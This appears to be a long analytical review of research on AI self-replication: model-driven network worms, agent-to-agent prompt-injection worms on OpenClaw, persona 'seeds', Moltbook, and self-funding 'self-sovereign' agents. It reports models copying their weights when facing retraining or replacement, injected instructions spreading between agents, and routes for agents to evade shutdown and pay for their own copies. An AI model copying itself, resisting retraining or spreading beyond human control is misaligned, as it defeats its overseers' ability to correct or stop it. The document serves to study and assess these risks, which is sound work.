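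The worm copied itself to 88% of the machines it took over, compared with 83% for Opus 4.6 and far less for the Qwen models in Palisade's tests. The difference is probably mainly because most of the Toronto copies were much smaller. When the worm reached a machine with a suitable GPU, it installed the language model there. On weaker devices, such as connected cameras, it installed only the agent software, which queried a machine that had the model and passed on the model's instructions.

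This also limits the claim by Guan and colleagues that removing one machine would not stop the worm. The claim holds only once the worm has several machines with GPUs. Until then, defenders who find the one machine that does the reasoning could shut it down and disable every copy that depends on it, without having to find the rest.

Guan and colleagues say that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but this figure appears to be wrong, since 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. Dividing 23.1 by 31.3, the average number of weaknesses the worm identified, gives 73.8%. The 61.8% they give for machines that received a copy is correct.

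The totals also don't show how fast the worm would spread on a larger network. In any outbreak that grows from one copy to 21, each copy makes an average of 20/21 new copies, whatever R was at the start. Estimating R would require the counts from the first days, before the worm began to run out of machines.

The Toronto result is more worrying than Palisade's in one respect, because the worm exploited three weaknesses that became public only in 2026, after its language model had been trained. It learned of them by reading the published warnings while it was running. Defenders have to publish such warnings so that people know what to fix, but many organisations take months to act on them.

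The language model in this worm ran on a single GPU, and researchers had previously considered models of that size too weak for such work. Guan and colleagues think that those models lacked knowledge more than the ability to make decisions, so they wrote an elaborate harness that supplied knowledge when the model needed it. If they are right, tests with a simple harness have underestimated small models. But because skilled people did part of the worm's work in advance by writing the harness, the experiment is good evidence of what a malicious programmer could build and weaker evidence of what a model could do if it had to write its own.

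### Small models on cheap devices

If a self-copying model needs expensive GPUs to run, defenders have relatively few machines to watch. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that within a year or less AI might hijack "the entire internet" with "a persistent botnet", a network of machines under an intruder's control. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) describes Anthropic's October study as apparently the first attempt to explain how that might happen.

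Zhou and Freeman (2026) conclude in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from being able to spread across cheap connected devices such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. They base this on several experiments, none of which shows the whole process on such devices.

One experiment tested whether cheap devices have enough computing power to run an AI model. TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says* describes how researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and ran Gemma4-26B-A4B, a model with about 26 billion parameters, across them. No box had enough memory for the whole model, so each held a small part and passed its results to the next. People divided the model and installed the parts. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, according to 华尔街见闻's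 *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese news report on the study. A token is a piece of text, on average somewhat shorter than a word.

At that speed, a reply of 500 tokens takes 21 minutes. An agent that needed 200 such replies to take over and set up one new device would take about three days. This is consistent with Zhou and Freeman, who expect such a system to have a doubling time of "days".

The same Chinese report gives the researchers' estimate for Kimwolf, an ordinary botnet made up largely of such boxes, which had more than two million devices at its peak. Divided into groups of 15, those devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model and together produce 80,000 tokens a second, as much as 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. At 0.39 tokens a second per group, the total would be only 52,000, so the estimate must assume somewhat faster devices.

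Either figure is surprisingly low. At the cloud prices that Air and colleagues quote, anyone could rent 40 such chips for $100 to $160 an hour, so two million hijacked boxes would add very little computing power for an attacker or an AI system with money. But they would offer a place to run that nobody has to pay for and no cloud company can close.

Growing from one group of machines to 133,000 groups would take 17 doublings, or about seven weeks at three days per doubling. The Code Red worm, which doubled every 23 minutes, would have needed less than seven hours.

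A second experiment tested whether a small model can install another model on unfamiliar hardware. Installation is a serious obstacle for a worm with a fixed program, because every type of device needs different software. Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware, including small Jetson circuit boards, Macs and a PC with a gaming graphics card. It installed Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size, rather than a copy of itself.

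The installing model succeeded more often when it could read notes left by earlier ones. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that the success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation, although the weights stayed the same. A worm that passed on such notes would get better at spreading as it spread, whereas Code Red's copies all repeated the same routine. It would presumably pass on wrong notes too.

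The third experiment combined the stages. GLM-5.2, a stronger open-weight model, had to spread an 8-billion-parameter model across eight machines on an isolated network. According to 华尔街见闻, it reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. The machines were ordinary computers in Google's cloud rather than TV boxes, and the researchers had removed some security measures. According to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model tested that completed this evaluation.

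The 8-billion-parameter model copied to the eight machines was far weaker than GLM-5.2, which directed the operation. Zhou and Freeman say that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer can do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them. A copy that lost contact with GLM-5.2 could probably not be relied on to continue.

Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2's present ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the historical rate. Palisade's results make that pace believable, since a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters went from no successes to a 13% success rate in one generation. But the forecast is about success in a simplified test. Some news reports turned it into the stronger claim that small models will replicate autonomously by the end of the year. Zhou and Freeman were more careful. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*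 quotes them as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

### How much the researchers made easy

| Experiment | Find a machine | Gain access | Move the weights | Start the copy | Copy repeats the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Supplied | Supplied | Yes | Yes | Not shown |
| Black and colleagues | Separate tasks | Separate tasks | Separate tasks | Separate tasks | Separate task |
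| Air and colleagues | Supplied | Yes, on very weak targets | Yes | Yes | Yes, three copies in a row |
| Guan and colleagues | Yes, among 33 machines | Yes, on seeded weaknesses | Only where there was a GPU | Yes | Yes, up to seven generations |
| Zhou and Freeman, with GLM-5.2 | Yes, among eight machines | Yes, with some security removed | Yes, a smaller model's | Yes | Yes, in the simplified test |

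The right-hand side of the table has filled up since 2025, but doubts remain about the left-hand side. Commenting on Palisade's study, Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist, compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly". Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* repeats his remarks from the *Guardian*. He thought the work was valuable, but expected a far less frightening outcome on a company network with even moderate monitoring.

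Air and colleagues concede most of this. Each of their targets had one weakness, had no firewall or intrusion detection, and stored the login details for the whole machine where the agent could find them, which real web applications rarely do. They also gave the agent the name of its target. Outside the experiment, it would have to find a server that is reachable, vulnerable and equipped with a suitable GPU. Air and colleagues think this search, which they didn't test, is probably the main obstacle.

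O'Reilly's objection applies only partly to the Toronto network, because the worm had to explore a mixed network whose weaknesses were of kinds that companies have. The part about monitoring still applies. Guan and colleagues gave the worm no means of hiding because they did not want to help criminals, so nobody knows how long a stealthier version would last.

How long a copy survives could matter more than how often its attempts to replicate succeed. Air and colleagues compare the 30 to 60 minutes that one replication takes with the 10 days that a typical organisation needs to notice an intruder. A copy that made one attempt an hour for 10 days could fail more than 99% of its 240 attempts and still replace itself. The comparison is probably too pessimistic, because the 10-day figure covers intrusions in general, and intruders often avoid conspicuous activity. Sending 119 gigabytes to a server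 and running its GPU at full load is easier to notice, although companies that work with AI do it every day. TechRadar reports that Anthropic's researchers expect the same trade-off between spreading fast and staying hidden for worms on home devices.

Antoine Casanova-Mazet, head of innovation at HIM Business School and a builder of AI systems, made a different objection in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. He described Palisade's system as "more a worm with a planner attached" than a consciousness that multiplies. That is a fair description, and Air and colleagues never claimed that the system was conscious. But the planner would let such a worm look for another way in after an update closed the first, which WannaCry could not do.

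The researchers' interests are also relevant. Anthropic sells access to models whose weights it keeps private, and it competes with companies that give theirs away, so a study that finds dangers in open-weight models is convenient for it. That is a reason for someone else to repeat the study, which would be cheap because the models are public and the 15 boxes cost about $825 in total.

Uuk and colleagues graded the evidence for self-replication as "speculative", based on models older than nearly all those in the 2026 experiments. The grade no longer holds for capability under laboratory conditions, because Palisade and the Toronto group, using different designs and different models, have each shown copies making further copies without human help. The grade still seems right for the claim that a model could sustain itself on the open internet while people try to remove it. The Korea Times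 reports that Anthropic's experiments did not show replication through commercial data centres either.

### Whether models try

None of these systems spread without human direction. The Fudan models and Palisade's agents were following instructions, and the Toronto group built its worm to propagate.

Other researchers have tested whether models will try to copy themselves, and Air and colleagues summarise several of their results. Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models control of a cluster of machines and put them under operational pressure, and more than half of the models attempted to replicate. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that a newer model would replace them. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests.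 When later given a chance to copy its weights out, it did so in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the comparison condition.

These are high rates, but the researchers had built a situation that gave the model a reason to copy itself. The 0.5% shows how strongly the behaviour depended on that situation. It is not known how often an ordinary deployment would resemble it by accident. AISI has reported no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, even as models' success rate on its replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

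Some of the models Palisade tested also tended to refuse to copy themselves. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 62% of the time when asked to make the first copy and 78% of the time at the third step. In a real chain, a copy that refuses would be as useless for spreading as one that crashed during installation. With refusals counted as failures, the model's success rate at the third step was 1.4% instead of 6%.

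Refusals are a weak defence, however. They were inconsistent and depended on how the researchers described the task, and anyone with an open model's weights can train it to stop refusing.

Air and colleagues expect AI models to become more inclined to copy themselves. Developers are training agents to pursue goals over longer and longer periods, and an agent is more likely to reach almost any goal if it keeps running and has more machines to use. This is an old argument in AI safety, and it has some merit. But an agent can also learn from its training that unauthorised copying leads to failure, and the argument alone doesn't establish which lesson will have more influence.

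Two of the main developers have lowered the status of replication in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy originally listed it among the capabilities that would trigger stricter safeguards. The 2024 version made it a checkpoint instead of a trigger, and the 2026 version dropped it from the policy's capability thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a release.

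A person could instruct a model to spread even if the model had no tendency to do so on its own. Criminals and governments already release worms. Every model that completed Palisade's process with its own weights is free to download, and the smaller ones need a single data-centre chip, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour. Someone who launched a worm built on one of these models might lose control of it, as Morris did with his in 1988, and it would then matter little in practice who had first wanted it to spread.

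To escape on its own, a frontier model would also have to get its weights out of its developer's systems and find enough hardware to run them. The largest models need far more than one or two chips. A frontier model might avoid both problems by setting up a smaller open-weight model in its place, as Opus 4.6 did when Palisade told it to, but the model that spread would then have only the smaller model's abilities.

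## Agents and prompts that spread without moving the model

A frontier model's weights are hard to steal and expensive to run, but an agent built on the model doesn't have to steal or run them. Most agents already send text over the internet to the company that holds the weights and read the reply, so a copy of such an agent needs only the harness, its instructions and access to some model.

OpenClaw is an open-source harness that anyone can download and run on their own machine. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. One OpenClaw agent differs from another mainly in a few text files that set out its personality, its working rules and what it remembers. If the owner switches an agent to another company's model, it keeps its name, memory and tasks, though it may do the tasks better or worse.

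### Copying the files that define an agent

In March 2026 a writer who goes by eggsyntax described the resulting risk in *Personality Self-Replicators*. A personality self-replicator is an agent that copies its defining files to another server and starts the copy running. The files total about 50 kilobytes, and the weights of the larger Qwen model in Palisade's experiment are 2.4 million times that size. Over a slow home connection of 10 megabits a second, the files would take 0.04 seconds to upload and the weights about 26 hours.

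The essay gives a harmless example. Alice tells her agent to set up a copy of itself at DigitalOcean, a cloud host, and goes to bed. The agent uses her account to rent a server, installs OpenClaw on it, copies its own files over and starts the second agent. The same process becomes worrying if Alice has stopped paying attention, or if no responsible person controls the server. Eggsyntax judged the technical steps well within the ability of early 2026 models. Black and colleagues had already included this kind of replication in RepliBench, under the label "API only", and eggsyntax credits them with the idea.

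An agent that spreads without moving the model depends on the company that runs the model, which can close the agent's account. The cloud host and the payment company can also cut the agent off, although cryptocurrency is harder to block. Security researchers might also find a flaw in the harness that lets them disable the agent.

Someone has to notice an agent before it can be shut down, and from outside it looks like any other web application that calls a language model. Eggsyntax expected shutdown to range from simple to very difficult. The hardest case would be an agent that used an open-weight model and ran on a network of machines with no central operator. The essay was prompted by Moltbunker, a project that advertised this kind of hosting for agents. Eggsyntax thought the project was probably a cryptocurrency scam, and a commenter who looked into it found no working demonstration.

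According to the essay, the likely harm is comparable to that of computer viruses and includes scams, phishing, spam and wasted compute, but not a threat to civilisation. Viruses can still be expensive and hard to eliminate. Police forces from eight countries seized the servers of the Emotet malware in 2021, and within a year it was spreading again.

### Objections and changing estimates

Several commenters doubted that the agents of early 2026 could do this. One who ran an OpenClaw agent for research said it was useful only with a frontier model, which was expensive, and that it kept asking for permission. Another had found that agents usually failed the tests websites use to keep bots out, so they would struggle to register for services. That objection may be weaker than it sounds, since AISI found models fairly good at navigating a cloud provider's website, though this was in a test.

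A third commenter expected the replicators' heavy use of model providers to expose them. Eggsyntax replied that providers together handle tens of trillions of tokens a day, and that it is unclear what would make a careful agent stand out.

One commenter gave a 50% chance of seeing such replicators by the end of 2026. Eggsyntax gave less than a 20% chance of serious harm in 2026, excluding scams that people start themselves, though this estimate had moved a lot in the previous month. The two estimates are compatible because most early replicators might well be too incompetent to do serious harm.

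Eggsyntax was optimistic mainly because only a few companies had models that could run an agent for long, and those companies could cut it off. That reason has become weaker, because by October an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, had completed Anthropic's replication test. An agent that runs on an open-weight model can escape a provider's ban, but it needs a GPU, which makes it more expensive and easier to spot.

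### Prompts that pass from agent to agent

Text can also take over an agent that somebody else has set up. A language model receives both its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as text, and it sometimes follows an instruction in an email or web page as if its owner had written it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. If the injected text includes an instruction to pass it on, it can spread from agent to agent while the agents and their models stay where they are. The agents' owners pay for the work it makes them do.

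*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a review of AI trading systems, summarises two early demonstrations from 2024. In one, Agent Smith, researchers put a manipulated image into the memory of one agent in a simulated population of up to a million. The image spread as the agents chatted in pairs, and it led almost all of them to drop their safety rules. If each affected agent passed the image to one new agent per round, reaching a million would take at least 20 rounds.

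The other demonstration, Morris II, used email assistants that look up old messages when they write new ones. A prompt planted in an email made each assistant leak data and forward the prompt to the next assistant. Zhang and colleagues object that the attack worked only in a simplified setting and stopped once the assistant no longer retrieved the planted message. But the attack spread through free text passed between agents, a common design that 10 of the 15 academic trading systems in the review use.

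Zhang and colleagues tested a worm on OpenClaw with its code and default safeguards unchanged. An earlier version of their paper called the worm ClawWorm. They ran several agents on one machine, isolated from the internet, and infected the first. That agent then tried to get a second agent to adopt the worm's instructions through a web page, an add-on from OpenClaw's marketplace, or a direct request. It had up to three attempts of eight exchanges each.

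A trial counted as a success only if the second agent stored the instructions permanently, carried out an attached command after a restart, and included the instructions in its reply to a later, routine request. With three routes, three commands, five models and 50 repeats of each combination, there were 2,250 trials.

| Model | Stored the instructions | Passed them on | Did all three |
|---|---|---|---|
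| Minimax-M2.5 | 96% | 95% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 89% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 63% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 64% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 55% | 40% |

The overall success rate was 63%, up from 46% on the first attempt alone, because a model that refuses once may comply when asked again. The add-on worked most often, at 82%, while the web page and the direct request each worked about half the time.

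The 63% figure understates how well the worm spreads, because an agent can refuse the attached command and still pass the instructions on. On average, the second agent passed them on in 73% of trials. Kimi-K2.5 was good at blocking the command but still tended to pass the instructions to other agents.

The researchers also followed 90 chains for up to five steps, apparently using Minimax-M2.5, the model that was easiest to infect. Chains that used the add-on averaged 4.8 steps and those that used the web page averaged 4.1, since every agent pointed the next one to the same file. When agents had to write out the instructions themselves, chains averaged 3.0 steps. The wording weakened as they rewrote it, from a coordinator's directive to a peer's suggestion.

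The projection for a real outbreak is much less reliable. Zhang and colleagues assumed 40,000 agents, each contacting five others per round. Even with Kimi-K2.5, about 95% of agents end up infected if operators clean 5% of infected agents per round. But the outcome depends on the number of contacts, which nobody measured. At the average success rate, the worm dies out in the same projection if each agent contacts one other per round and operators clean half of the infected agents.

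In tests on four of the models, adding the strongest written warning that the researchers found in public use to an agent's instructions reduced the worm's success rate from 65% to 37%. Restricting which commands an agent could run blocked the worm's attached commands but didn't stop it from spreading. A sandbox, a sealed-off environment that discards changes afterwards, stopped the worm completely because an infected agent could no longer permanently alter its own standing instructions.

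OpenClaw already includes a sandbox, but none of the 50 real configurations the team found on GitHub had it switched on. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, and people who publish their configuration may be less careful than most. Switching the sandbox on by default would be an obvious improvement, even if some users turned it off because it got in their way.

The weakness extends beyond OpenClaw. An adapted version of the worm succeeded in 57% of trials on Hermes Agent, an independently developed harness, and *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports a worm that crossed between different harnesses with no human action. These are still laboratory results. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread in real channels, where other messages compete for an agent's attention and a person may notice a strange request. *Personality Self-Replicators* mentions ClawHavoc, a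 campaign outside the laboratory that used malicious add-ons for agents, but attackers distributed those add-ons rather than agents recommending them to each other.

### Personas that people pass on

Chatbots need their users to post on Reddit for them. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Adele Lopez, 2025) describes chatbot characters, or personas, whose users published material that could recreate the personas. Lopez searched by hand through what she estimated were hundreds if not thousands of possible accounts, mostly on Reddit.

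In the typical case, a ChatGPT user came to believe in April 2025 that the chatbot had "awakened" as a persona. The user began posting the persona's writings, which were full of talk about spirals, recursion and AI consciousness. Some users also published "seeds", which are prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in somebody else's chatbot, or "spores", which store enough information to restore one specific persona. Lopez tried a few seeds on the newer ChatGPT 5, and about half produced the intended sort of persona.

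Lopez's account is good evidence that people posted a lot of this material and that some of the seeds worked, but it can't show how many personas the seeds produced. She looked for striking cases, had no comparison group, and found only a few transcripts showing how a persona had begun. She also listed drug use and mental illness among the strongest predictors, which is hard to establish from Reddit accounts. She acknowledged that it was still unclear exactly what she was looking at.

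Much of the wave may have come from a shared source rather than from users spreading it to each other. Most of these users were talking to the same model, GPT-4o, and Lopez reports that the main themes seemed to arise independently in most cases. Some users were upset to find "their" insights in other people's posts.

The timing also suggests a common source. The surge began shortly after OpenAI updated the model on 27 March and faded after the company withdrew it on 7 August. The wave would have looked like an epidemic even if seeds had an R well below 1 throughout.

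People also disagree about the users' motives. One reader of the essay argued that users may have thought they were helping a sentient being in trouble, which would make this misguided altruism, not parasitism. Lopez replied that a persona can still harm the person who spreads it, even if that person means well. She thought it most likely that the pattern kept itself going without the persona planning any harm, but she didn't rule out that some personas acted deliberately. Imitation among users who enjoyed the attention would also explain much of the pattern.

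OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o shows that a provider can take a model away from all its users with one decision, but that users can push it to reverse that decision. Users campaigned for the model's return, and OpenAI restored it within days.

### How much of Moltbook was the agents' own doing

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026 and seemed to show agents influencing each other on a large scale. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days. They posted about their own consciousness, founded a religion based on crustaceans and wrote manifestos against humanity. People shared screenshots of the posts around the world.

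The security company Wiz soon found that people were behind much of the activity on Moltbook. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the forum's 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each, and that people could post while posing as agents. Wiz's Gal Nagli described the site as "largely humans operating fleets of bots" (Fortune, 2026).

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to try to distinguish autonomous accounts from human-influenced ones. OpenClaw agents wake up at set intervals, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly. A person who tells it to post disrupts that pattern. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap, then classed accounts with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838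 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

None of the six viral themes began with a clearly autonomous account. One of them, agents' talk of "my human", came from the forum's suggestions for posts. Four accounts wrote roughly 32% of the comments, almost all of them on a single day.

The percentages are rough. A person's script can post at regular intervals, and an agent left alone may post irregularly because it only sometimes finds something to reply to. Neither the content of the posts nor the details of the accounts' owners matched the timing classes, so Li relied mainly on a 44-hour shutdown after which every agent had to log in again. But the paper gives conflicting descriptions of what followed. In one, human-influenced accounts came back first because their owners were there to log them in,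 while in the other, autonomous agents came back first because they needed no manual help. The finding that people ran much of Moltbook doesn't depend on the shutdown, because Wiz had the ownership records.

Other studies also found plenty of automation but did not establish autonomy. The busiest account in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) made 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about one every three and a half minutes. Posting that much requires automation, but a person could easily have written the script and the prompts.

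About a third of messages on Moltbook were copies of viral templates, and 2.6% of content contained prompt injections, according to studies that Li cites. These counts don't show how many agents obeyed the injected instructions. More than 93% of comments got no reply, but that is only mildly reassuring, because a planted instruction can affect an agent that reads it without replying. eggsyntax noted that Moltbook had lost nearly all its momentum by March.

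### Whether copies could evolve

Eggsyntax's more serious worry is that replicators would improve by natural selection once there were many of them. This requires that copies differ, that they pass on their differences, and that those differences affect how long copies last or how many successors they leave.

Agents would vary easily, since an agent changes whenever it adds a line to its own files. Unlike a bacterium, it could also change itself on purpose. Inheritance works well if the agent copies its files exactly and worse if it rewrites them, as happened with the direct requests in *AgentWorm*. Copies that call a company's model don't fully inherit their abilities, though, because if the company retrains the model, every copy that uses it changes on the same day.

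Selection needs many copies and many generations. One commenter expected replicators to produce large numbers of poorly funded offspring. A parent with one unit of the cryptocurrency ether could give a single copy enough money for about 500 million tokens, or a hundred copies enough for 5 million each. If a thief emptied one wallet, the other 99 copies would keep running. But R would still have to stay above 1 for long enough for selection to act. Eggsyntax pointed out that many evolutionary lines go extinct.

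The same commenter warned against removing only some of the copies, by analogy with antibiotic resistance. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 copies are easy to find and 10 are well hidden, and that a clean-up removes 99% of the easy ones and 20% of the hidden ones. About 18 copies survive, 8 of them hidden, so the hidden kind rises from 1% of the population to 45%. If both kinds then grow back equally fast to a total of 1,000, the same clean-up removes only 64% of them, down from 98% the first time.

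An incomplete clean-up still reduces the harm and gives defenders more time, so the commenter went too far in concluding that defenders shouldn't use a measure unless they can be reasonably sure it will stop every replicator it is aimed at. An agent that hides probably also spreads more slowly. Defenders don't have to catch every copy if they can keep R below 1 for both the hidden kind and the obvious one. The example better supports the conclusion that defenders shouldn't expect the same result from repeating the same clean-up.

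Some of the ingredients have appeared separately. The success of WannaCry's harmless versions was a kind of selection, but it involved no AI. In Anthropic's experiments, models that inherited notes from earlier models got better at installing other models, but the researchers arranged the succession and nothing had to compete to survive. Lopez's seeds may come closest, because people wrote, tested and reposted them, but she did not track which versions spread further.

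None of these studies tracks a line of agents that copied themselves in the open and got better at copying. Most agents on Moltbook didn't stay active long enough for that to happen. Of the 629 accounts that Li classed as autonomous in the first days, 474 posted nothing during the rest of the two-week study, probably because their owners had lost interest.

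## Paying for computing power without a human owner

Running an AI agent costs money, so a copy can keep running only while someone pays for its computing power. That could be a person who keeps paying willingly, the agent itself if it earns enough, or the owner of a machine that the agent uses without permission.

People pay for nearly all agents today, and they may continue to even when agents could pay for themselves. Segerie (2024) warned in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* that researchers were giving too little attention to AI that copies itself and adapts in the wild. A commenter on Segerie's post expected AI to replicate with human help before it did so alone. This seems likely because if an agent earns more than it costs, somebody will want to own it and keep the profit.

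### The self-sovereign agent

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, April 2026) describes an agent that would no longer need an owner. It defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that can sustain its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, and can plan and act through digital interfaces without ongoing human participation. Such an agent has four properties: it works without real-time oversight, obtains enough money or compute to do without a fixed sponsor, can move or copy itself between hosts so that no single company can easily shut it down, and changes its methods when conditions change.

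Qu and colleagues consider only agents that pursue an objective their developer set, like steady revenue. Such an agent could follow its instructions perfectly and still be beyond its developer's control.

They divide the path to such an agent into four levels:

| Level | What the agent can do | How people can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks while a sponsor pays | End the process or revoke its credentials |
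| 2. Self-funding | Hold money, buy services and cover its costs | Shut down the one host or account it depends on |
| 3. Persistent through copies | Pay for new copies faster than people remove them | Remove copies faster than new ones appear |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also revise its own strategies and code | As at level 3, against an agent that adapts to each countermeasure |

Qu and colleagues argue that the necessary parts already exist. Whoever holds the key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls the money in it, without needing a bank account or a legal identity. Some model services and cloud hosts accept cryptocurrency. Agents can do some paid work and install software on a rented server.

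Developers have joined only some of these parts together. Truth Terminal, a chatbot, manages a social media account and a wallet. In Spore.fun, agents with wallets reproduce and compete in a shared environment. But Qu and colleagues point out that most such projects depend on a single source of income, usually issuing meme coins, cryptocurrencies whose value comes mainly from jokes and attention. The Toronto worm copied itself, adapted to each machine and used its hosts' processors, but it earned no money.

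Qu and colleagues acknowledge that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet. Building one is hard partly because an agent's early mistakes affect its later work, and an agent that rewrites its own instructions may break something that used to work.

An agent also does not always have to reach the levels in order. One that takes over other people's machines can spread without being able to pay for itself, as the Toronto worm did in the laboratory.

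### When a paying population grows

Qu and colleagues give separate conditions for self-funding and persistence. An agent funds itself if its expected revenue covers the cost of running the model, tools and servers, plus transaction fees and failed attempts. It persists if new copies are made faster than existing ones are removed, which is also the condition for worms. But if the agent has to buy its own copies, persistence depends on self-funding, because the agent pays for new copies with the revenue left after its other costs.

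Suppose each copy earns *r* a day and costs *c* a day to run, a new copy costs *k* to set up, and people remove a fraction *d* of the copies each day. If each copy spends its whole surplus on new copies, it pays for (*r* − *c*)/*k* of them a day, so the population grows at a daily rate of

*g* = (*r* − *c*)/*k* − *d*.

Suppose *c* is $48, the price of a data-centre chip for a day at $2 an hour. The other numbers are invented: each copy earns $60 a day (*r*), a new copy costs $100 (*k*), and people remove 5% of copies a day. Each copy has $12 a day left over, enough for 0.12 new copies. After removals, the population grows by 7% a day and doubles in about ten days. If each copy earns only $50 a day, the population shrinks by 3% a day and halves in about 23 days.

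Running a copy costs $48 a day, but each copy must earn $53 a day to keep the population steady. A copy lasts 20 days on average, and in that time it has to save $100 for its replacement. Agents that only just cover their running costs will therefore die out, though slowly. The reproduction number R is 2.4 when each copy earns $60 a day and 0.4 when it earns $50.

Fairly small changes can stop the growth or nearly stop it:

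| Change to the example | Growth per day |
|---|---|
| No change | +7% |
| People remove 10% of copies a day | +2% |
| The developer takes half the surplus | +1% |
| Setting up a copy costs $300 | −1% |
| Each copy earns $50 | −3% |

Qu and colleagues expect people to set up these agents in one of three ways. Each copy could have its own wallet, all copies could share one with the developer, or each could keep its own and pay the developer part of its surplus. They think the two arrangements that pay the developer will probably come first. If the developer took half the surplus, the doubling time would rise from ten days to about 70. A shared wallet would also let the developer stop the whole population by withdrawing the money.

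The formula assumes that each copy earns the same amount no matter how many copies exist. But copies that do the same kind of work would compete for the same customers, so each copy's earnings would fall as the population grew. Growth would stop once those earnings reached $53. Segerie asked more simply whether an AI could continuously earn the $1 an hour that a GPU might cost, and also expected the number of AIs to level off.

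The formula also treats income as steady. An agent that gets paid once a month needs $1,440 in reserve to reach its first payday, far more than the $100 in the example. Qu and colleagues worry that an agent rewarded for revenue could drift into fraud, which might pay better than honest work. If it did, *r* would rise, but fraud would also give the police a reason to look for the agent, which would raise *d*.

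### What agents have earned

There is very little evidence on what agents earn. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 LinkedIn post by someone named Benavides, whose agent wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about $29 a day, so an agent that cost $48 a day would lose about $19 a day.

Running costs can be lower. The AI company MiniMax says that its M2.5 model can run for about $1 an hour in some configurations, or $24 a day. At that price, the blog-writing agent would have between $4 and $5 left over each day, and the population in the example would nearly break even, shrinking by only about 0.4% a day. This estimate relies on one person's account of a single week, and it assumes that a second agent could publish another 2,000 posts a week and earn just as much.

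The Remote Labor Index, a 2025 benchmark by Mazeika and colleagues, tests whether agents can complete freelance projects from start to finish. Qu and colleagues report a success rate of 2.5% for one leading agent, or about 40 attempts for each acceptable result. If each attempt used one hour on a $2 chip, the compute would cost $80 per successful project, which is less than many freelance jobs pay. The agent's reputation would be a bigger problem, because 39 out of 40 clients would receive work they couldn't use. Agents have improved considerably since that test, so the 2.5% figure probably understates what they can do now.

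Neither result measures profit. Qu and colleagues note the lack of comprehensive benchmarks that track both an agent's revenue and its costs. One such test could give an agent a small budget and check whether it has gained or lost money after three months.

A windfall could matter more to an AI agent than regular income. A 2025 BBC headline, cited by Qu and colleagues, called the agent Truth Terminal a crypto millionaire. A million dollars would rent one chip at $2 an hour for 57 years. The growth condition applies to a population that has to pay for its own replacements, so it has little bearing on a single agent with that much money. But a cryptocurrency fortune can collapse in value, and the agent still needs someone to accept it as a customer.

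### Identity checks

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which draws on RepliBench, lists the same weakness. Much of this evidence is old. The safety report's chart of replication skills covers Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken.

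A test by AISI in July 2026 suggests that the barrier has weakened. Herald Business' *AI agents met on the real internet* (2026) reports that agents opened several accounts on the software site GitHub and got past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. A CAPTCHA only checks whether a visitor seems human, so the test doesn't show that these agents could have rented a server from a host with strict identity checks, which may ask for a passport and a matching face.

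An agent might not need to pass the check itself. It could pay a host that takes cryptocurrency and asks few questions, or hire a person to open the account. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a site where agents can already hire people for tasks in the physical world. But investigators could question the person hired, who could also close the account or keep the money.

### Skynet, an agent designed to live off its victims

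An agent that steals computing power can meet the growth condition with almost no income, since the victim pays most of *c* and *k* falls to the cost of breaking in. But *d* is likely to rise, because victims have a reason to remove the agent.

On 21 October 2026 the security company Symantec described an agent built on this principle. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026), Symantec had put a decoy online that looked like an unprotected AI model. The agent's operators mistook it for a real one and sent it their full instructions. The instructions were for the model to find new targets, steal data and passwords, install software that mines cryptocurrency, and reinfect machines. In what the operators called "Skynet" mode, the agent could take up to 100,000 steps without asking anyone for approval, which would last nearly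 twelve days if each step took ten seconds.

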